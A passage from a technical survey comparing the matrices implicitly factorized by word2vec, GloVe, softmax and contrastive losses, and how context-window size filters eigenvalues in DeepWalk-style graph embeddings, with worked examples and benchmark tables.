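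Another setting makes the program randomly discard occurrences of very frequent words, which changes the weights but not the target. A word that makes up 5% of the text is kept about 16% of the time. In the 2025 analysis by Karkada and colleagues, discarding words this way multiplies a pair's real and noise occurrences by the same factor, which cancels in r.

### Noise-contrastive estimation, GloVe and softmax

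Noise-contrastive estimation also trains a model to separate real pairs from noise, but it accounts for the known probability of each noise word when scoring a pair. Levy and Goldberg found that its target is log(A_ij/d_j) − log k, the shifted log probability of the focus word given the context word. This target divides by the context word's degree but not the focus word's, so the focus word's overall frequency still affects the matrix.

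GloVe, a word-embedding program from 2014, fits the logarithms of the counts directly. It minimizes

Σ f(A_ij) (w_i·c_j + a_i + b_j − log A_ij)²

over pairs that occur at least once, where f gives each pair a weight based on its count, and a_i and b_j are learned biases, one number per word. The inner products therefore approach log A_ij − a_i − b_j. If each bias equals the logarithm of its word's frequency, what remains is PMI plus a constant. The loss doesn't enforce this, because the vectors can absorb part of a bias if they have dimensions to spare. Williams and Heidenreich discuss earlier measurements in which the biases grew faster than log frequency, at least for the most frequent words. The inner products of such words would then lie below PMI.

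Language models are trained to predict the next token with softmax cross-entropy loss. For focus word i, softmax turns the row of inner products x_ij into probabilities e^(x_ij)/Σ_l e^(x_il). The loss is lowest when these probabilities equal the observed proportions A_ij/d_i, which are the entries of the transition matrix P. Adding the same number to every x_ij in a row doesn't change the probabilities, so the target for x_ij is log(A_ij/d_i) + s_i for any s_i. Williams and Heidenreich derived the version with s_i = 0 for pairs that occur.

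The model's output probabilities thus match P, but its inner products match the entrywise logarithm of P. In the two-word example, log P has the rows (−0.22, −1.61) and (−0.69, −0.69). These rows have different sums, so the flat vector, which is an eigenvector of every transition matrix, isn't an eigenvector of log P. Even if the model's outputs match P, its embeddings may therefore not follow P's eigenvectors.

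| Loss | Target for w_i·c_j | Pair that never occurs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skip-gram with negative sampling | PMI − log k | −∞ |
| Noise-contrastive estimation | log(A_ij/d_j) − log k | −∞ |
| GloVe | log A_ij − a_i − b_j | left out of the loss |
| Softmax cross-entropy | log(A_ij/d_i) + s_i | −∞ |

For word pairs that co-occur, these targets all equal log A_ij plus terms that depend only on the row or only on the column. Centring both the rows and the columns removes these terms. In the two-word example, the log counts, the PMI table and log P all become the same table, which has 0.35 on the diagonal and −0.35 off it. If all the months co-occur with one another, their centred 12×12 block is also the same for every target in the table. Trained vectors can still differ, because the losses weight errors differently and because PCA on an untied model centres only the word side. Raw counts,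 P and the graph Laplacians involve no logarithm, so centring doesn't make them match these targets.

Pairs with zero probability have a larger effect under softmax when training continues for a long time. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) studies an idealized model in which context vectors can take any value, there are at least as many dimensions as words, and the penalty on vector length is vanishingly small. The model's logits, the scores that enter the softmax, split into a part that stays finite and a part that grows without limit. The growing part eventually determines the directions of the vectors. It depends on which words ever follow a given context, not on how often they do.

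Zhao and Thrampoulidis approximate the growing part with a table that has a one where a word occurs after a context and a zero where it doesn't, then subtract each context's average. If 3 of 10 words can follow a context, those three get 0.7 and the others get −0.3. The approximation is proven for symmetric cases and supported by experiments in others. In a small artificial dataset of sentences about organisms, the table's strongest pattern separated plants from animals, and the next separated mammals from other animals. For random walks on an unweighted graph, the table of ones and zeros is the adjacency matrix, so softmax training could eventually lead back to a centred A instead of log P.

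### Deriving M* from a simpler loss

The PMI result gives the best inner products without a dimension limit, and a decomposition then has to impose the limit afterwards. Karkada and colleagues instead simplified the loss first and then found its exact minimum under the limit. Near x = 0, the function log(1 + e^(−x)) is approximately log 2 − x/2 + x²/8. Let a be a pair's count and b its chance level, with k = 1. Up to a constant and a factor of 2, the loss for the pair becomes

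a(x²/4 − x) + b(x²/4 + x)

Its derivative is (a + b)x/2 − (a − b), which is zero at

x = 2(a − b)/(a + b) = 2(r − 1)/(r + 1)

This is the entry M*_ij. Completing the square turns the loss into (a + b)/4 times (x − M*_ij)², so frequent pairs still have more weight. Karkada and colleagues therefore divided each pair's terms by a + b. This gives all pairs equal weight, which their result about the top eigenvectors of M* requires.

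Dividing by a + b departs from word2vec, but Karkada and colleagues justify it as a stand-in for discarding frequent words, which also flattens the weights. They tested the two simplifications separately on a 41-million-token corpus. The quadratic approximation hardly changed how the strengths of the modes developed during training, while the equal weights made the modes develop more independently. The tied vectors cause little trouble because M* had 4,795 non-negative eigenvalues for a vocabulary of 10,000 words, so a 200-dimensional model never reaches the negative ones.

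PMI = M* + M*³/12 + M*⁵/80 + ⋯, so M* and PMI nearly agree for moderate associations but differ substantially when r is far from 1 in either direction.

| r | PMI | M* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −∞ | −2 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | −1.64 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.67 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 1.64 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 1.96 |
| 10 million | 16.12 | 2.00 |

The upper limit of 2 limits the effect on the fit of rare words that co-occur by chance, such as the pair above with a PMI of 16.1. It also hides real differences, since a pair that co-occurs at 100 times the chance level gets almost the same value as one at 10,000 times. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) also builds on M* and notes that it corresponds to a slightly different objective than PMI does.

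The simplified loss also predicts that modes with larger eigenvalues are learned first. Starting from very small random vectors, a mode with eigenvalue λ appears after a time of about (1/λ) ln(λ/s²), where s² is its initial strength. If s² is 0.001, a mode with eigenvalue 10 takes 0.9 units of time and one with eigenvalue 1 takes 6.9. Stopping training early therefore has much the same effect as using fewer dimensions.

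### Decomposed tables against trained vectors

Training and direct factorization can produce different vectors even when they share a target matrix. Levy and Goldberg compared the two methods on 1.5 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They factorized the shifted positive PMI matrix with singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the best squared-error fit, and compared the result with trained word2vec vectors. With k = 1 and 100 dimensions, the word2vec loss was 26.1% above its optimum for SVD and 31.4% above it for the trained vectors. Increasing the dimensions to 1,000 reduced these gaps to 24.2% and 7.4%. With k = 15 and 1,000 dimensions, the gaps were 265% and 6.0%. Levy and Goldberg suspect that SVD does worse at larger k because the shifted matrix has more zeros, which pull the fit towards zero.

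Whether SVD or word2vec did better depended on the task. When Levy and Goldberg compared similarities between word vectors with human ratings of word pairs, the best correlations on one dataset were 0.691 for SVD and 0.666 for word2vec. On grammatical analogies such as "good is to best as smart is to smartest", SVD answered at most 44.8% correctly and word2vec 62.7%. These analogies rely on common words such as "the" and "had", so Levy and Goldberg conjecture that word2vec does better because it gives frequent pairs more weight.

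Karkada and colleagues ran a similar comparison with M*, using 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The table gives the correlation with MEN and WordSim353, two sets of human similarity ratings.

| Source of the vectors | Analogies correct | MEN | WordSim353 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained word2vec | 68.0% | 0.744 | 0.698 |
| Trained with the simplified loss | 65.1% | 0.755 | 0.682 |
| Decomposition of M* | 66.3% | 0.755 | 0.683 |
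| Decomposition of positive PMI | 50.6% | 0.740 | 0.690 |
| Decomposition of PMI | 8.4% | 0.448 | 0.221 |

M* and positive PMI score about the same on similarity ratings but differ more on analogies. PMI does far worse than M* even though the two approximate each other, which Karkada and colleagues attribute to PMI's very negative entries. Scores alone wouldn't show that M* gives the same eigenvectors as word2vec, so they also compared the principal components. The first three components of both word2vec and the simplified model concerned biography, government and geography. Components 11 to 13 of word2vec matched components 10 to 12 of the simplified model. The match to positive PMI was weaker.

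Dey and colleagues' results also suggest that a large part of the problem is how unseen pairs are treated. They generated artificial text with a 500-word vocabulary from a known PMI table, so they could measure each method's error. SVD of the shifted positive table became less accurate as the corpus grew, while methods that filled in the unseen entries did about as well as word2vec. They also used the vectors to classify film reviews as good or bad. As k rose from 1 to 5, accuracy fell from 82% to 70% with the shifted positive table, but stayed at 79% with word2vec and at 82% with their preferred method of filling in entries.

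Squared error sometimes works better, however. *What the Vec?* (2018) reports better results on all its semantic tasks with a least-squares loss than with word2vec's own loss, for 500-dimensional vectors trained on a small corpus. Benchmark scores therefore don't reliably show which matrix a model has factorized.

### What the logarithm removes

The benchmarks compare whole tables, so they don't show which eigenvectors a transform changes. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) works this out for an artificial language. Each word has several two-valued attributes, such as royal or not and male or female, and each attribute affects co-occurrence independently. In the simplest version, an attribute of strength s multiplies r by 1 + s if two words share its value and by 1 − s if they don't.

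In an example with the words "man", "woman", "king" and "queen", royalty has strength 0.8 and gender has strength 0.5. "King" and "queen" share only the royalty value, so their r is (1 + 0.8)(1 − 0.5) = 0.9. The ratio table, the PMI table and M* have the same four eigenvectors here but different eigenvalues.

| Eigenvector (man, woman, king, queen) | Ratio r | PMI | M* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
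| Flat (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4.00 | −2.62 | −1.90 |
| Royalty (−1, −1, 1, 1) | 3.20 | 4.39 | 3.53 |
| Gender (−1, 1, −1, 1) | 2.00 | 2.20 | 1.58 |
| Royalty × gender (1, −1, −1, 1) | 1.60 | 0.00 | 0.46 |

The last pattern groups "man" with "queen" and "woman" with "king". It exists in the ratio table because the effects of the attributes multiply. The logarithm turns the product into a sum with one term per attribute, so the PMI table doesn't have this pattern. The entries of M* deviate slightly from the logarithm, so M* has a weak version of it.

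Product modes break analogies such as king − man + woman = queen, which must hold in every coordinate. This one holds for royalty and gender, but in the product coordinate the left side is −1 − 1 − 1 = −3, while "queen" has 1. Product modes can also displace useful ones. If we add a third attribute of strength 0.3, the ratio table's eigenvalues are 3.2 for royalty × gender and 2.4 for the third attribute, so a four-dimensional embedding of the table keeps the product and drops the attribute.

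Korchinski and colleagues proved that with d attributes the PMI table has at most d + 1 modes, while the ratio table can have 2^d. In simulations with eight attributes, embeddings from the PMI table solved every analogy once they had eight dimensions, however much the attributes varied in strength. Embeddings from the ratio table did well only if the strengths were nearly equal and the embedding included whole groups of modes with similar eigenvalues.

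On Wikipedia text, with 10,000 words and a standard set of 19,544 analogies, the logarithm of the ratios also gave better accuracy than the ratios themselves. Korchinski and colleagues added 0.01 to each ratio before taking the logarithm, so word pairs that never occurred together got a value of −4.6 instead of −∞. This limits how negative the entries can be, and Karkada and colleagues blame very negative entries for PMI's low score. Real words don't fit the model exactly, and Korchinski and colleagues give "bank", which has several meanings, as an example.

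### From inner products to Laplacians

An untied model's word vectors can be stretched without changing the loss if the context vectors shrink to match, so even an exact theorem about their inner products doesn't determine the word vectors. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (2019) points out that stretching changes cosine similarity, the usual measure of how alike two word vectors are. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0, but tripling the first coordinate of both raises it to 0.8. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) removes the ambiguity by fixing as many context vectors as there are dimensions, which word2vec does not do.

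Some losses lead to a graph Laplacian, though none of the targets so far is one. *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (2021) studies image models, where A_ij records how often altered images i and j come from the same original. The loss sums −2x over real pairs and x² over independent pairs, so each pair contributes a term proportional to −2A_ij x + (d_i d_j/N) x². The minimum is at x = r, with no logarithm, and squared error is weighted in proportion to d_i d_j.

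That weight is a product of one number per item, so the factorization has an exact solution. The table to factorize has entries √d_i r_ij √d_j, which equal N A_ij/√(d_i d_j). Apart from the factor N, this is D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2), the matrix that L_sym subtracts from the identity. *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Helping Contrastive Learning* (2023) uses the same equivalence. Recovering the embeddings requires dividing entry i of each eigenvector by √d_i, which gives the eigenvectors of L_rw.

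Word2vec approaches the same solution if all associations are weak. Suppose k = 1 and every r is close to 1. Then log r is approximately r − 1, and the weight ab/(a + b) is approximately half the chance level, which is again proportional to d_i d_j. The rescaled table is D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2) without its leading mode, so the embeddings follow the non-constant eigenvectors of L_rw. M* is also approximately r − 1 here, but the simplified loss weights all pairs equally, so its embeddings follow the eigenvectors of the table A_ij N/(d_i d_j) − 1. These generally differ from the eigenvectors of L_rw unless all degrees are equal. Ordinary text is far from the weak-association limit, since most word pairs never co-occur and some co-occur at thousands of times the chance level.

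## How the context window changes the matrix

The same data give a different table of counts for each context window T. For random walks on a graph, an exact formula describes how the table depends on T. Text follows no such formula, although researchers have measured how the window affects word vectors.

The formula comes from work on DeepWalk, a 2014 program that learns a vector for each node of a graph. DeepWalk takes many random walks on the graph, treats each walk as a sentence and trains word2vec's skip-gram model on these sentences. *Network Embedding as Matrix Factorization* (Qiu, Dong and colleagues, 2018) derives the matrix that this training factorizes when it uses negative sampling.

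### From random walks to powers of P

On a connected, undirected graph, a long walk spends a share d_i/vol(G) of its steps at node i, where vol(G) is the sum of all degrees (called N above). If the walker is at i, the probability that it is at j exactly s steps later is (P^s)_ij, an entry of the transition matrix multiplied by itself s times. As the walks get longer, the share of pairs at distance s that consist of i followed by j converges to

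(d_i/vol(G)) (P^s)_ij

Swapping i and j gives the same number, because a walk on an undirected graph has the same statistics forwards and backwards. DeepWalk counts all distances from 1 to T equally, so the share of i and j among all pairs is the average of this expression over s. Dividing by the chance level d_i d_j/vol(G)² gives the ratio r. Skip-gram's target is log r − log b, where b is the number of noise nodes per real pair (called k above). For DeepWalk, the target is therefore

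log( vol(G) · (1/T)(P + P² + ⋯ + P^T) · D⁻¹ ) − log b

with the logarithm taken of each entry separately.

This is the shifted PMI matrix of a new weighted graph, in which the edge between i and j has weight d_i (P^s)_ij averaged over s. A wider window changes which nodes are connected and how strongly, but every node keeps its original degree because each row of P^s sums to one.

With T = 1, the new graph is the original one, and the target is log(vol(G) A_ij/(d_i d_j)) − log b. Qiu and colleagues show that this is also the target of LINE, a program that samples edges instead of walks. The target is −∞ for any two nodes without an edge between them. If the graph is unweighted and all degrees are equal, all the finite entries are the same, so replacing −∞ with any other fixed number gives a matrix with the eigenvectors of A. With T = 2, nodes that share a neighbour also get finite entries.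 The whole matrix is finite once T is at least 2 and at least the largest distance between any two nodes.

The proof excludes bipartite graphs, whose nodes fall into two groups with edges only between them. All paths and stars are bipartite, as are rings with an even number of nodes, so the proof leaves out many of the small graphs theorists like to use. The pair frequencies still converge for these graphs, because averages over a long walk settle even if the walker alternates between the groups. The restriction matters only for results about infinitely wide windows. Qiu and colleagues also assume that noise nodes appear in proportion to their degree, while LINE in practice raises the degree to the power 3/4, as word2vec does with word frequency.

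Some papers assign DeepWalk a different matrix. Yang and Liu (2015), in *Comprehend DeepWalk as Matrix Factorization*, derived the logarithm of the average probability of walking from i to j, without the division by d_j. Kojaku, Radicchi and colleagues (2023), in *Network community detection via neural embeddings*, give DeepWalk the same matrix up to a constant, because they assume that it draws noise nodes uniformly. They assign the version divided by d_j to node2vec. The two versions differ by log d_j in each column, so the undivided one retains more information about degree. According to Kojaku and colleagues, DeepWalk's main dimension tends to reflect degree, while node2vec's does not.

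In the original node2vec, each step of the walk depends on the previous two nodes. A walker that has just moved from u to i returns to u with weight 1/p, moves to a common neighbour of u and i with weight 1, and moves to any other neighbour of i with weight 1/q. When p = q = 1, this is an ordinary random walk, the case Kojaku and colleagues analyse. For other settings, the pair frequencies cannot be computed from powers of a single matrix of node-to-node probabilities. Qiu and colleagues instead give a formula for each entry of the target, which sums over every possible previous node u, using the long-run frequency of the step from u to i and the probability of then reaching j. They left a matrix form for future work, so the eigenvectors cannot be read directly from the formula.

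### The filter on the eigenvalues

If Pu = λu, then P²u = λ²u, P³u = λ³u and so on. The average of the first T powers of P therefore has the same eigenvectors as P, and each eigenvalue λ becomes

f(λ) = (1/T)(λ + λ² + ⋯ + λ^T)

Qiu and colleagues call f a filter. An eigenvalue of 1 stays at 1 for every window, and the others shrink by different amounts.

| Window | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.5 | λ = −0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
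| T = 1 | 0.900 | 0.500 | −0.900 |
| T = 2 | 0.855 | 0.375 | −0.045 |
| T = 10 | 0.586 | 0.100 | −0.031 |

As T grows, positive eigenvalues keep their order, but the ratios between them increase. The mode at 0.9 is 1.8 times as strong as the mode at 0.5 for T = 1 and 5.9 times as strong for T = 10. Negative eigenvalues shrink toward zero much sooner, because odd and even powers have opposite signs and nearly cancel. At T = 10, no negative eigenvalue ends up below −0.041. A wide window thus has much the same effect on zigzag modes as tying the word and context vectors. An untied model that fits the average gives the modes at −0.9 and 0.9 the same priority when T = 1, but when T = 2 it puts the mode at 0.5 well ahead of the mode at −0.9.

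Qiu and colleagues illustrated the filter on Cora, a network of 2,708 scientific papers and the citations between them. They ignored the direction of the citations and kept the largest connected piece. The eigenvalues of D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2), which are also those of P, ran from 1 down to −0.971. With T = 10, the filter shrank practically all the negative eigenvalues and the small positive ones to near zero. For example, it changed −0.971 to about −0.013.

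The window's effect on eigenvectors depends on which matrix one builds from the new graph. The table covers connected, non-bipartite, irregular graphs, and d is a graph's list of degrees.

| Matrix of the windowed graph | Effect of a wider window |
| --- | --- |
| P, L_rw, L_sym | Same eigenvectors; the filter changes the eigenvalues |
| A | Eigenvectors change; the matrix approaches ddᵀ/vol(G), whose only mode is the degrees |
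| L | Eigenvectors change; the matrix approaches D − ddᵀ/vol(G), whose eigenvectors sort nodes by degree |
| PMI, M* | Eigenvectors generally change; all entries approach 0 |

Predictions from the normalized Laplacians can therefore use the original graph, whatever the context window, but for predictions from A or L we have to specify whether we mean the original graph or the windowed one.

### Does DeepWalk follow the normalized Laplacian?

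Qiu and colleagues conclude that DeepWalk in effect produces a low-rank transformation of the normalized Laplacian. To get there, they drop the logarithm and the constant from the target and rewrite what remains as

(1/T)(P + ⋯ + P^T) D⁻¹ = D^(−1/2) U f(Λ) Uᵀ D^(−1/2)

The columns of U are the eigenvectors of L_sym, and f(Λ) is the diagonal matrix of filtered eigenvalues. Without the outer factors D^(−1/2), this would be an eigendecomposition, and the target would have the Laplacian's eigenvectors. But multiplying by D^(−1/2) on each side mixes the columns of U, so they aren't the target's eigenvectors unless all degrees are equal. The columns of D^(−1/2)U, which are the eigenvectors of L_rw, can't generally be the target's eigenvectors either. The target is symmetric, so its eigenvectors for different eigenvalues are orthogonal, while the columns of D^(−1/2)U generally are not. Qiu and colleagues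 prove that the target's eigenvalues are at most the filtered ones divided by the smallest degree, but their proof doesn't cover the directions of its eigenvectors.

Kojaku and colleagues tried to justify dropping the logarithm. With a wide window, a walker's position depends little on where it started, so every ratio r is close to 1 and log r is close to r − 1. This leads them to the same product, minus its leading mode. They then state, incorrectly, that its eigenvectors are those of L_sym multiplied by D^(1/2). If γ is an eigenvector of L_sym, the product maps D^(1/2)γ to a multiple of D^(−1/2)γ, which is a different vector when degrees differ. The error has little effect on their main theorem because it concerns random graphs with two equally large communities and a high average degree, where degrees are nearly equal.

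Word2vec's loss can also restore the link to a normalized Laplacian, at least for wide windows. When every r is close to 1, the loss's error weights cancel the outer factors. The trained vectors then follow the eigenvectors of L_rw, as in the weak-association case above, but here each eigenvector is multiplied by the square root of |f(λ)|. So a trained DeepWalk model can have different main directions from a factorization of the same target that weights all errors equally, and only the trained model follows a normalized Laplacian.

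In the two-word example from earlier, the logarithm's effect fades as the window size T grows. The only eigenvalue of P besides 1 is 0.3, which the filter reduces to 0.043 at T = 10. The leading eigenvector of the PMI table is (0.48, −0.87) at T = 1 and (0.39, −0.92) at T = 10, which is closer to the corresponding eigenvector of L_rw, (0.37, −0.93). They agree this well partly because there is only one non-constant mode. With more modes, an equally weighted fit would still mix them, however wide the window.

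In a more practical test, Kojaku and colleagues generated networks of 100,000 nodes with 2 or 50 communities and tried to recover the communities from 64-dimensional vectors. A mixing parameter μ runs from 0, where communities are separate, to 1, where they no longer exist. In theory, no method can detect communities above μ = 1 − 1/√⟨k⟩, where ⟨k⟩ is the average degree. This limit is 0.86 for an average degree of 50 and 0.55 for 5. When the average degree was 50, both node2vec and Laplacian eigenmaps detected communities up to about the limit. When it was 5, Laplacian eigenmaps did badly even when the communities were well separated, while node2vec did almost as well as belief propagation, which is theoretically optimal for sparse graphs of this kind.

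Node2vec and Laplacian eigenmaps performed differently on sparse graphs, although they should have failed together if node2vec's vectors were just the normalized Laplacian's eigenvectors. The approximations linking the two methods are weakest on sparse graphs, but Kojaku and colleagues leave the reason for the difference to future work. On networks with unequal degrees and community sizes, the ranking was mostly reversed, and Laplacian eigenmaps did best except when edges were very sparse. Part of node2vec's shortfall there came from the clustering step, which tends to find groups of similar size. Laplacian eigenmaps also did much worse with 16 dimensions than with 64, while node2vec did not.

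### The infinite window

As T grows, every pair's co-occurrence approaches the chance level and the PMI matrix shrinks to zero. Chanpuriya and Musco (2020), in *InfiniteWalk*, multiplied it by T to keep the limit from vanishing. With b = 1, they found that T times the PMI matrix converges to

M∞ = vol(G) · D^(−1/2) (L_sym⁺ − I) D^(−1/2) + J

where J is the matrix of ones. L_sym⁺ is the pseudoinverse of L_sym, which has the same eigenvectors but replaces every eigenvalue except zero with its reciprocal. The smoothest non-trivial patterns have the smallest eigenvalues in L_sym and therefore the largest in L_sym⁺.

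With an infinite window, a mode of P with eigenvalue λ has strength λ/(1 − λ) between the outer factors. This is 9 for λ = 0.9, 1 for λ = 0.5 and −0.47 for λ = −0.9, so the weaker modes remain. A bipartite graph also has λ = −1, where the limit doesn't exist because T·f(−1) is −1 for odd T and 0 for even T. Storan and colleagues give the identity M* = 2 tanh(PMI/2), and 2 tanh(x/2) is close to x when x is small, so M* has the same limit as PMI on all other graphs.

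M∞ is also closely related to the combinatorial Laplacian L. Chanpuriya and Musco showed that, apart from its diagonal, M∞ equals vol(G) times the pseudoinverse L⁺, plus a constant and terms that depend only on the row or only on the column. Centring the rows and columns removes these additions and leaves vol(G)(L⁺ − D⁻¹), with D⁻¹ centred in the same way.

The correction D⁻¹ matters less for smoother patterns. An eigenvector of L with nonzero eigenvalue λ has eigenvalue 1/λ in L⁺, while no entry of D⁻¹ exceeds 1 divided by the smallest degree. Eigenvectors of L with eigenvalues far below the smallest degree are therefore nearly eigenvectors of the centred M∞ too. Von Luxburg gave the same condition for L's eigenvectors to be informative.

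For very wide windows, the weights in the loss determine which Laplacian applies. Equal weights lead to L with a correction for degree, and word2vec's own weights lead to L_rw. Both results hold only when associations are so weak that the logarithm can be ignored.

### How much the logarithm matters at ordinary windows

DeepWalk's usual window is 10. To see how close this is to infinity in practice, Chanpuriya and Musco approximated the finite-window PMI matrix by log(1 + M∞/T), raising any value below a tiny positive number to that number before taking the logarithm. They then set negative entries to zero in both the approximate and exact matrices and compared the two on three networks: BlogCatalog (friendships between bloggers), a set of interacting human proteins, and a network of words that occur near each other on Wikipedia. At T = 10, the error was 0.1% of the size of the exact matrix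 for BlogCatalog, 4.2% for the protein network and 0.5% for the word network. At T = 1, it was between 136% and 259%. The protein network has the largest error at T = 10 and also the slowest-fading mode, with an eigenvalue of 0.80 compared with 0.57 and 0.50 for the others.

In this approximation, T appears only inside the logarithm, so a narrow window compresses strong associations more than a wide one does. Suppose two entries of M∞ are 20 and 2. With T = 1, they become log 21 = 3.04 and log 3 = 1.10, so the first is 2.8 times the second. With T = 10, they become 1.10 and 0.18, a ratio of 6.0, and the ratio approaches 10 as T grows.

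Both teams tested their matrices by predicting node labels. Qiu and colleagues factorized the DeepWalk target directly, using a method they call NetMF. They raised every entry below 1 to 1 before taking the logarithm, kept 128 dimensions and trained a linear classifier. The labels were interests for BlogCatalog and the photo site Flickr, biological states for the proteins, and parts of speech for the Wikipedia words. The table gives micro-F1 scores in percent, which combine precision and recall over all labels. Training used the labels of 1% of the nodes for Flickr and 10% for the other datasets.

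| Network | LINE (T = 1) | NetMF (T = 1) | DeepWalk (T = 10) | NetMF (T = 10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BlogCatalog | 23.6 | 33.0 | 29.3 | 38.4 |
| Proteins | 10.9 | 16.0 | 12.1 | 18.2 |
| Wikipedia words | 41.8 | 49.9 | 36.1 | 46.2 |
| Flickr | 25.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Direct factorization beat the trained vectors in seven of eight comparisons. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the limited number of walks DeepWalk samples, though NetMF also differs in how it weights errors and treats negative entries. The wider window helped NetMF on three networks and hurt it on the Wikipedia word network. When every label counts equally, however common, LINE did best on that network, with 9.7% against 9.3% for NetMF at T = 1 and 8.4% at T = 10. Qiu and colleagues conclude that short-range connections are enough there because the network is dense, with an average degree of 77.

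Chanpuriya and Musco repeated the task on the three smaller networks. Factorizing M∞ gave poor results on all three. Factorizing log(1 + M∞/10) gave results close to NetMF's and generally as good as or better than DeepWalk's and LINE's. If T = 10 were wide enough for the weak-association argument, the two matrices would be nearly proportional and would have scored about the same. The scores differed, so at least some associations at T = 10 are still too strong for the linear theory. The main directions of DeepWalk's target can therefore differ from those of any Laplacian, even when the degree factors are handled correctly.

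The approximation also did well with T = 1, where it matches the exact matrix poorly. The T = 10 version did better on the BlogCatalog and protein datasets, and the T = 1 version did better on the Wikipedia word dataset. NetMF shows the same pattern when the window itself changes. Chanpuriya and Musco conclude that the window matters largely because it sets the strength of the nonlinearity.

They then tried a much cruder nonlinearity, replacing the largest entries of L⁺ with 1 and all others with 0. For BlogCatalog and the proteins, the largest 5% became ones. This binary matrix matched NetMF on the proteins and nearly matched it on BlogCatalog, but did less well on the Wikipedia words. The exact shape of the logarithm doesn't seem essential for these tasks. As with word benchmarks, though, similar scores don't imply similar eigenvectors.

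There is still no general theory of how the entrywise logarithm changes a matrix's eigenvectors, and Qiu and colleagues write that good tools for analysing this logarithm are not available. NetMF's version for wide windows can approximate the matrix inside the logarithm from a few hundred eigenpairs, but it then has to compute every entry, take the logarithm and factorize the result from scratch.

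### Windows over text

Powers of P don't give the right probabilities for text, because a word can depend on more than the word just before it. In "neither rich nor poor", "nor" comes two places after "neither". P² gives this pair a low probability because "nor" rarely follows words like "rich" in general. A two-word window over text therefore contains information that can't be computed from the one-word table.

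*When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* studies the opposite extreme from a random walk, a model in which word order doesn't matter. Each document mixes K topics, and every word is drawn independently from that mixture, so two words in the same document are equally strongly associated at any distance. A wider window gives more pairs for estimating the ratios but doesn't change their true values. The ratio table minus 1 has exactly K − 1 modes, all with positive eigenvalues. Taking the logarithm spreads this structure over more modes. In simulations where each topic used few words and each document few topics, the leading K − 1 modes held between 68% and 89% of the total absolute eigenvalues of log r.

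Real text presumably has both grammatical associations that fade within a few words and topical ones that last for paragraphs. If so, the window size determines how much each kind contributes to the matrix. Measurements of word vectors are consistent with this.

A word's nearest neighbours tend to share its function when the window is small and its topic when the window is large, as *Revisiting the Context Window for Cross-lingual Word Embeddings* (2020) shows with examples. *The Role of Context Types and Dimensionality in Learning Word Embeddings* (2016) tested this against human ratings. Scores on a test of topical similarity fell as the window narrowed. On two tests of functional similarity, the best vectors used grammatical relations as context instead of a window. *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015) treats whole sentences, paragraphs or documents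 as very large windows, which it expects to produce topical vectors. The Wikipedia word network may be another example, since its labels are parts of speech and the narrow window predicted them better.

The nominal size of a window can be misleading because most programs give distant words less weight. For each focus word, word2vec draws a window size between 1 and its maximum L, with equal probability. A word at distance s is inside the window with probability (L − s + 1)/L, so its weight falls linearly with distance. GloVe uses weights of 1/s. With a maximum of 3, for example, a word at distance 2 has weight 2/3 in word2vec and 1/2 in GloVe (Lison and Kutuzov, 2017, *Redefining Context Windows for Word Embedding Models*).

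Applying these weights to a random walk with a maximum distance of 10 makes the filter a weighted average of the powers of λ.

| Weights, T = 10 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.5 | λ = −0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 0.586 | 0.100 | −0.031 |
| Linear (word2vec) | 0.677 | 0.164 | −0.089 |
| 1/s (GloVe) | 0.723 | 0.237 | −0.214 |

GloVe's weights leave the negative mode about seven times as strong as equal weights do.

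Papers that use the same formula for M* may therefore factorize different matrices. Storan and colleagues used context windows of sixteen words with linear weights for months, three chords with equal weights for Bach's chorales, and thirty words with equal weights for stars and constellations. Karkada and colleagues, who used the same window as the one for months, report that their results are not strongly sensitive to this choice. Symmetry is a possible reason in the case of the months. If co-occurrence depends only on the interval between two months, whatever the window, then all the resulting 12×12 tables are circulant and share the same sine and cosine eigenvectors. The window can then change the strength of each wave but not its shape, whereas for words without such a symmetry it can change both.

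Lison and Kutuzov ran the broadest comparison of window settings, training 96 skip-gram models on each of two corpora. Gigaword is a collection of news text that averages 21.7 tokens per sentence, and OpenSubtitles is a collection of film and television dialogue that averages 7.3. They varied the maximum distance (1, 2, 5 or 10), how context words were weighted, which side of the word the window covered, whether it could cross sentence boundaries, and whether very common words were removed first. Each score in the table is an average over all models with that setting. The SimLex-999 columns show correlations with human ratings of word similarity, and the analogy columns show the share of correct answers.

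| Setting | SimLex, subtitles | Analogies, subtitles | SimLex, news | Analogies, news |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left side only | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Right side only | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Both sides | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Within sentences | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| Across sentences | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.65 |

Letting the window cross sentence boundaries made a large difference only for the subtitles, where a ten-word window usually runs into the end of the sentence. Removing common words, which brings the remaining words closer together, raised analogy scores from 0.34 to 0.43 for subtitles and from 0.64 to 0.68 for news. Narrow windows did best on SimLex-999. Analogies tend to favour wide windows, but the best maximum distance for them was 10 for subtitles and only 2 for news. Replacing linear weights with ones based on the square root of distance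 had no consistent effect.

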